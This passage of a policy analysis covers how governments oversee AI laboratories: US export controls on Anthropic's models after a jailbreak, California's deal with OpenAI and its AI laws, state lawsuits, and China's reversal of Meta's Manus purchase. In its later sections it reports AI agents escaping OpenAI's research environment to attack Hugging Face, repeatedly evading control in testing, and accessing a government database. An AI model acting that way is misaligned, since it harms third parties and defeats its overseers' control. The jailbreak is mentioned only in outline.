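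Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The regulations let the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for this concern, but it found no precedent for using either ground to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

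Under the deemed-export rule, the order could apply even inside Anthropic's offices. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco counts as sending it to Canada. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

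It is doubtful whether using a model releases any technology. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that potential access to technology does not alone count as a release under the bureau's 2016 rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

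The Commerce Department might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as a release for models when the rules do not do so for ordinary software.

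*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control. Each would affect different people and raise a different legal problem.

| What the government controls | Whom the licence requirement affects | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model weights | Foreign employees with access to the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this would not justify cutting them off |
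| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who could obtain such answers | The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The bureau has long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, still considered the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review was more sceptical. Legion, a customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Next Web (2026). It sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The department ended the controls a week later, so deciding whether Legion was right was no longer urgent.

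### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way of phrasing requests that got round its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's products.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the administration's version. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the company refused and the government used export controls as a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the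 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had done that evaluation.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. The jailbreak had led Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It did not mention the request that Sacks said it had refused.

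Anthropic's version is better supported, because the company named the models it tested and officials have published no evaluation. But the company was judging its own product, and the government may have had intelligence it could not publish. Both sides agree that the safeguards failed to block something they should have blocked. The decision to withdraw a model should depend on whether that failure gave attackers anything they could not easily get elsewhere, and the two sides disagree about this.

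The government's concern was plausible. Anthropic itself had said in April that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought a company that describes its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

The episode also shows how little the government's monitoring had contributed. American officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but a private company made the finding that led to the shutdown afterwards. Britain's institute had helped with the same testing from abroad, so a government did not need to be the home state to test the model. Being the home state did matter for stopping the model, because Britain could at most have restricted its use in Britain.

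### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick credited the company with addressing the risks. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* also records. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

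Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests in everyday programming more often. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the model had to be shut off for 18 days. Officials might answer that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities.

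The government also obtained promises. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list includes:

- earlier government access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
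- Anthropic staff to work alongside government evaluators during testing;
- prompt notice to officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- compute for government testing and research.

These commitments would improve monitoring. Anthropic says they partly continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of them result from the order. They are also voluntary and do not require OpenAI or Google to do the same.

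OpenAI nevertheless delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6, although officials had not sent it an export-control letter. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had intended to launch the model openly and had limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

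### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence for frontier models. The government decides what standard a model has to meet, who can use it first and when the public can have it. Officials call the scheme voluntary, but companies have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework the June order had called for, but declined to publish it.

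Commentators who usually disagree with the Democratic-leaning think tank reached much the same conclusion. A writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto approval regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) described it as "a licensing system in disguise". Kessler's testimony to Congress supports them. When a Democratic member asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, the evidence comes from only two companies, and officials may have examined other models and let them through without delay.

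The administration had reason to act quickly if a model could help people attack banks or power grids. Writing a public rule can take months, during which anyone could use the jailbreak. Some opponents accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Amodei had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks.

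The objections are mostly to how the government used the power. Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts", and noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Four House members, two from each party, asked for the missing standards in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted. Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the export letter and did not need to. Kessler also doubted that more regulation would increase national security.

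Secrecy makes it hard to rule out a political motive for the order. Published criteria would have let outsiders check for one. Hegseth celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. This does not show that Lutnick acted for the same reason, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests the concern extended beyond one company. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the same discretion to give a political party early access to a model, or to favour a company in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but the present arrangement has few safeguards against them.

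Safety also suffers when companies cannot tell what will get a model banned. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before releasing it, yet the model was shut off three days after release. A company that expects such treatment may share less with officials or conclude that cooperation offers little protection. But the threat of a shutdown also gives laboratories a strong reason to fix faults quickly, and Anthropic did so in about two weeks. Clear standards would keep most of that incentive while letting companies know what to fix before launch.

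The case therefore strongly supports one part of the argument for keeping laboratories at home. The American government could stop a model worldwide within hours because the company that controlled it was subject to American law and faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. But the power to stop models improves safety only if officials use it on the right ones, and they have published nothing that allows anyone to judge whether Fable was more dangerous than the models they left alone.

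### The effect on foreign staff and customers

The order was particularly awkward for a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that lasting controls would make it hard to recruit abroad. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70%, and conclude that such a ban would lock out most of the engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. They do not give the number who are neither, which is the relevant figure.

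Customers abroad lost access even if their governments were friendly to the United States, and Britain asked for an exemption. The loss also affected cyber defence, because the organisations using Mythos 5 relied on it to protect their own systems. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the US government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

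Foreign developers soon advertised models that the American government could not switch off. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as free of borders. The following day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" with its Fugu Ultra model.

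Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, and Sakana's slogan leaves little doubt. It is much less plausible for the models, because competitive models take a long time to train. The order gave foreign developers a good selling point, but Chinese open-weight models were gaining users long before June. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, their share of use grew from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026.

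The amount of business American laboratories lost is unclear, because an advertisement does not show that customers switched. But foreign governments and companies now have a concrete reason to keep an alternative available. If the American government uses its power to shut off models too freely, enough of those governments and companies could move to open-weight models that its orders to American laboratories would affect less of the AI people use.

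The order may also affect where laboratories want to be based. In the earlier example's terms, it raises r, the cost of staying under American rules, especially for a company that sells to foreigners and employs them. It also raises m, the cost of moving, because the government could use the same powers over model weights to stop a company from leaving. The administration did not offer Anthropic lighter rules to keep it, so this case did not involve the kind of bargain that critics fear. The company and its customers bore most of the cost.

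### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The government's new powers did not let it permanently monitor what laboratories do before a model is ready for release. Private agreements have started to fill this gap. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

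OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators may see things that a test shortly before release would miss, such as how a company uses a model internally and how fast AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff depend on Anthropic for access and cannot order it to do anything. If they found something alarming, they could publish a warning, subject to redactions, and the government would still have to decide whether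 to act and under which law.

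## California: OpenAI's promise to stay

American states have their own powers over companies. In October 2025, California obtained OpenAI's written promise to keep its headquarters in the state, along with commitments on safety. Seven weeks earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving. Charity law gave the attorney general, Rob Bonta, a say in how OpenAI could reorganise itself, so he could negotiate without an AI law.

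### Why the attorney general could bargain

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity, and it irrevocably pledged its assets to that purpose. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money, and in 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of that arm. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both challenge the plan, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

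Delaware had power over OpenAI because OpenAI was incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California relied on its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes its attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. The act applied to OpenAI because it covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI did both.

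No court decided how far California's power went. American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as the duties of its directors, so OpenAI could have argued that the matter belonged to Delaware. Opponents of the restructuring had petitioned Bonta to act and argued that this rule did not apply. OpenAI (2025) answered the petition in a letter to Bonta's office, which noted the dispute in a footnote and set it aside.

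Investors had made $19 billion of OpenAI's funding conditional on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had good reason to avoid a long lawsuit, because it might have lost the money even if it eventually won. That risk gave both attorneys general more bargaining power than their legal case alone would have.

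In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, later said that the company "made several changes as a result of those discussions" with the two offices (Fortune, 2025). In the final structure the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation owns about 26% of it, a share worth $130 billion at the time.

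### What OpenAI promised

In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions that include keeping the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California. However, this promise is "subject to the NFP [nonprofit] Board's ability to advance the mission" and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that the mission required a move, they could argue that the memorandum allowed it.

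OpenAI must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of California. The same notice applies to a change in control of the company, a change to its mission, or a reduction in the nonprofit's rights over it. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, but has no explicit veto. The state would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The promise to stay covers only headquarters, so OpenAI could build all its new data centres in Texas without notifying the attorney general.

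Under the main safety term, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. California cannot order the committee to stop a model, but it receives advance notice if OpenAI wants to change the committee's authority.

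OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. These terms allow a form of monitoring, but the memorandum gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a data centre.

| Term | Does it depend on OpenAI being in California? |
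| --- | --- |
| Headquarters stay in the state | Yes |
| 21 days' notice | Only the part about moving headquarters |
| Safety committee can halt a release | No; Delaware obtained the same term |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | No; the company's Delaware charter contains this rule |
| Regular meetings and information | No, though proximity makes meetings easier |
| San Francisco court hears disputes | No; OpenAI consented to this court, although its orders are easier to enforce against managers and assets nearby |

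Delaware's list of conditions is the best evidence that the safety terms did not depend on OpenAI having its headquarters in the state. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured the same powers for the safety committee, the same duty on directors and advance notice of major changes in governance. The Delaware Department of Justice lists no condition about where OpenAI has its offices. The memorandum with California would also remain in force if OpenAI moved to Texas, because it ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI would still have to hold the meetings with California.

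This kind of leverage is also hard to repeat. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not begin as charities, so Bonta could not have demanded similar terms from them in return for approving a reorganisation.

### The reports that OpenAI might leave

On 8 September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if regulators blocked the company's restructuring. SFist (2025) called this a "last-ditch" option. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had "no plans to leave". The report and the denial could both be true, since executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

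When the deal became public on 28 October, Sam Altman wrote on X that he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. He contrasted this with the behaviour of other companies. But a newspaper report of a threat to leave can put pressure on officials even if no executive repeats the threat to them.

Leaving California would have been a poor way to escape the attorneys general. Delaware would have kept its authority because OpenAI was still a Delaware nonprofit. California could have claimed authority over the charitable assets already in the state and tried to stop OpenAI from moving them. Relocating would also have taken time, and the investors wanted a quick restructuring. If Bonta's office saw this, the possibility of a move should have had little influence on the safety terms.

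The state did care about keeping the company, though. The memorandum's opening paragraphs refer to thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety. No public record shows whether he accepted weaker terms on charitable assets or safety to get that commitment.

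### Critics of the deal, and its first year

Some critics thought Bonta should have demanded much more. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. Their precedent, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The coalition also objected that the same people could sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the safety committee to be more independent.

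Elon Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called OpenAI's restructuring "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk owned a rival laboratory and was already suing OpenAI, so he had his own reasons to object. The coalition's complaint about the boards has more support. A safety committee is only useful if its members are willing to delay a profitable product, and directors of both organisations are also responsible for the company's finances.

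A year later, critics of the deal reviewed the results in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The memorandum had required a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The review also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years, although OpenAI closed two of them in 2024, before the deal.

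California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents getting out of OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 and attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it discovered this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Quarterly meetings could not have warned officials about an attack that OpenAI's managers did not know about. Technical monitoring inside the laboratory might have warned them, but the memorandum does not provide for it.

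The attorney general had better tools for acting after the event. Bonta opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He did not need the memorandum to do this, and it did not stop him from suing, because both sides had reserved their rights in other disputes.

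### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators had already tried to regulate all the large laboratories, and opponents had also warned then that companies would leave. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat.

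OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Several California Democrats in Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state. Wiener answered that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered.

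This reply rebuts the simplest version of the warning. A laboratory that moved its head office to Texas but kept its Californian customers would have taken on the expense of moving and still been subject to the bill. Other versions are more plausible. Founders might have started new companies elsewhere because they expected California to add more rules, and a laboratory might have released some models later in California than in other states.

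Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main stated objection, though, was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and could give the public a false sense of security. The message does not show how much the fear of losing companies influenced him.

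Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law by the same senator, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
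- send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore gives California information, including some about unreleased models. It omits the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Most of the duties apply wherever a developer has its headquarters, but the protection for employees is most useful to people who work in California.

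### Whether any laboratory left

The large laboratories stayed in California. OpenAI still had its principal place of business in San Francisco in June 2026, and Anthropic was still there when it filed to sell shares that October. Google and Meta also remained in the state.

The closest thing to a departure is the case of xAI, Musk's laboratory, which became part of his rocket company SpaceX. In July 2024, Musk had announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas, citing a Californian law about transgender pupils. The merger therefore put xAI under a Texan parent, but it was not a response to AI safety rules, and Musk had publicly supported SB 1047. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI sued the state in federal court over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A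 lawsuit is often cheaper than a relocation, and it may remove the rule.

These facts count against the idea that any regulation will drive laboratories away. The laboratories could also have moved to another American state, which is much easier than leaving the country, and they did not. But the facts do not show what would have happened under SB 1047, which never took effect. SB 53 costs a large company little, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

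OpenAI has since changed its position. After the Hugging Face attack, it urged Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Both resemble requirements in the bill it had opposed two years earlier, so its objections in 2024 were a poor guide to what it would later accept.

### Anthropic's proposal for court orders

In September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order creating a working group to recommend, within two months, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic responded in a letter dated 15 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, describes the procedure it proposed:

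1. Independent evaluators examine a laboratory's models and report risks to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general decides whether a model poses a near-term risk of catastrophic harm.
3. If so, the attorney general asks a court to pause it.
4. The court can stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

The letter also supports placing outside safety auditors inside the leading companies. Laboratories would pay into a state-run fund that pays the auditors, making the auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. Anthropic agreed that laboratories should be able to switch off their models quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It also wanted narrower measures, such as turning off a single agent or cutting off one customer.

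This would restore, in a different form, the power to stop that California lost with SB 1047. It would also avoid some of the problems with the federal export order against Anthropic, because officials would have to present evidence to a judge and the company could answer it before losing access to its product for weeks. The main weakness is the high threshold, because the attorney general might not be able to prove a catastrophe is near until it is too late to prevent one, especially if the evaluators missed the problem.

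OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October. It backed shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but did not support court orders to block risky models, according to Stanciuc. So the two largest laboratories in San Francisco both accepted more monitoring but differed on whether courts should be able to block a model.

The location of a lab's headquarters matters most for orders that forbid the lab to use a model internally or train it further, activities that rules about sales do not cover. A judge in San Francisco can enforce such an order much more easily if the lab's managers work nearby.

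### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued without waiting for such a law. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco's Superior Court, seeking to block further development of frontier models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases the case on a Californian statute against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It cites incidents in which AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. It also quotes the defendants' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

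Those statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but the plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under this statute, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The judge would then have to decide that a general law on business conduct justifies freezing an entire line of research, although California's legislature has never voted for such a freeze. A freeze would also leave Chinese laboratories free to continue.

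Bonta's own suit, filed in the same court on 16 November, is narrower and does not have to meet the requirement about lost money. He accuses OpenAI of violating the same statute and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

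If Bonta wins, California will have shown that it doesn't need a special AI law to control how a laboratory tests unreleased models, though it will have acted only after an attack on another company. The suit also undermines the fear that a host state would go easy on a laboratory to keep its jobs and taxes, since California sued OpenAI 13 months after the company promised to stay.

### What states without the headquarters can do

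Other states have also acted against OpenAI, some of them before California. Florida sued on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accepts that the company's principal place of business is in San Francisco, and bases the Florida court's authority on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state and the revenue they bring in. Florida also sued Altman personally. According to Digital Policy Alert, it asked in September for a temporary injunction, which would apply before a full trial.

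Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company broke their consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Such suits can change a company's behaviour. In August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

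Other states can also demand information from OpenAI. In June, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). New York and California led the inquiry together, so access to the evidence was not limited to California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

A government can therefore sue a laboratory it does not host over harm to local customers, if it has a suitable law and a court whose orders the company has strong reason to obey. An American state such as Florida could collect a fine from OpenAI in California more easily than a foreign government such as France could, because each state's courts generally have to enforce the final judgments of the others.

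The headquarters matters more when the dispute does not involve local customers. Under Supreme Court precedent, a company can usually face any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Elsewhere, the claim has to be connected to what the company does in that state. A claim in Florida over a local family's conversations with ChatGPT clearly meets this test, but a claim in another state over an internal OpenAI experiment that harmed a company there may not.

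The Hugging Face attack may show where the boundary lies. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena about the company's safeguards. If OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama would have to convince a court that the experiment had enough to do with Alabama. California would not have that difficulty as long as OpenAI's headquarters stayed in San Francisco.

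## China: blocking the sale of Manus

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. By September Manus was independent again. The order went much further than what California could ask of OpenAI, which was a promise to stay and three weeks' notice of a move.

Manus makes agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or booking travel with little human help, and is not a frontier laboratory. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains that it builds them on Western companies' language models, so keeping Manus gave Chinese officials no frontier model to test and no large training run to stop. The case is good evidence of how a government can pull back a company that has formally moved abroad, but it does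 little to show that doing so makes dangerous models easier to control.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched the Manus agent in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million the following month. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

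American rules may have been one reason for the move. Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the United States largely bars investment in China's AI sector and restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The US Treasury had reportedly looked into Benchmark's investment. If these rules drove the move, Manus left China to escape American restrictions on Chinese companies, not to avoid safety rules at home.

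Singapore attracts many companies in this position. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) lists the country's attractions as low taxes, its regulatory environment, a US tariff of only 10% and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Nobody knows how many Chinese-founded companies have moved there, though Reuters reported that the trend was accelerating. Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a company keeps its ties to China behind a Singaporean headquarters. The practice has often failed to satisfy either Washington or Beijing. TikTok set up an international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States, and the fashion company Shein became Singaporean but had not managed to list its shares anywhere by April 2026.

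Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta, in a deal worth about $2 billion. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million within eight months of launch. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

### How Beijing undid the deal

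On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced that it and other agencies would examine the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that the review covered export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then reportedly told them they could not leave China.

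The commission published its decision on 27 April. It prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to cancel it, but gave no reasons. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in AI under security review rules that took effect in 2021 (Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*). Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

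At first it was unclear how anyone could cancel a sale that had closed four months earlier. Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and early investors had been paid. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) compared the task to unscrambling eggs. Tech Brew doubted that Beijing could block the purchase of a company no longer based in China.

Meta nevertheless began to separate the businesses. From the start of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, all early investors in Manus, planned to buy it back for $2 billion (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). By July Tencent was negotiating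 to become Manus's largest shareholder.

Manus announced its return to independence in August. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale, and gave them a chance to back it up first. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that the founding team was running the company again by early September.

### Why moving to Singapore did not protect Manus

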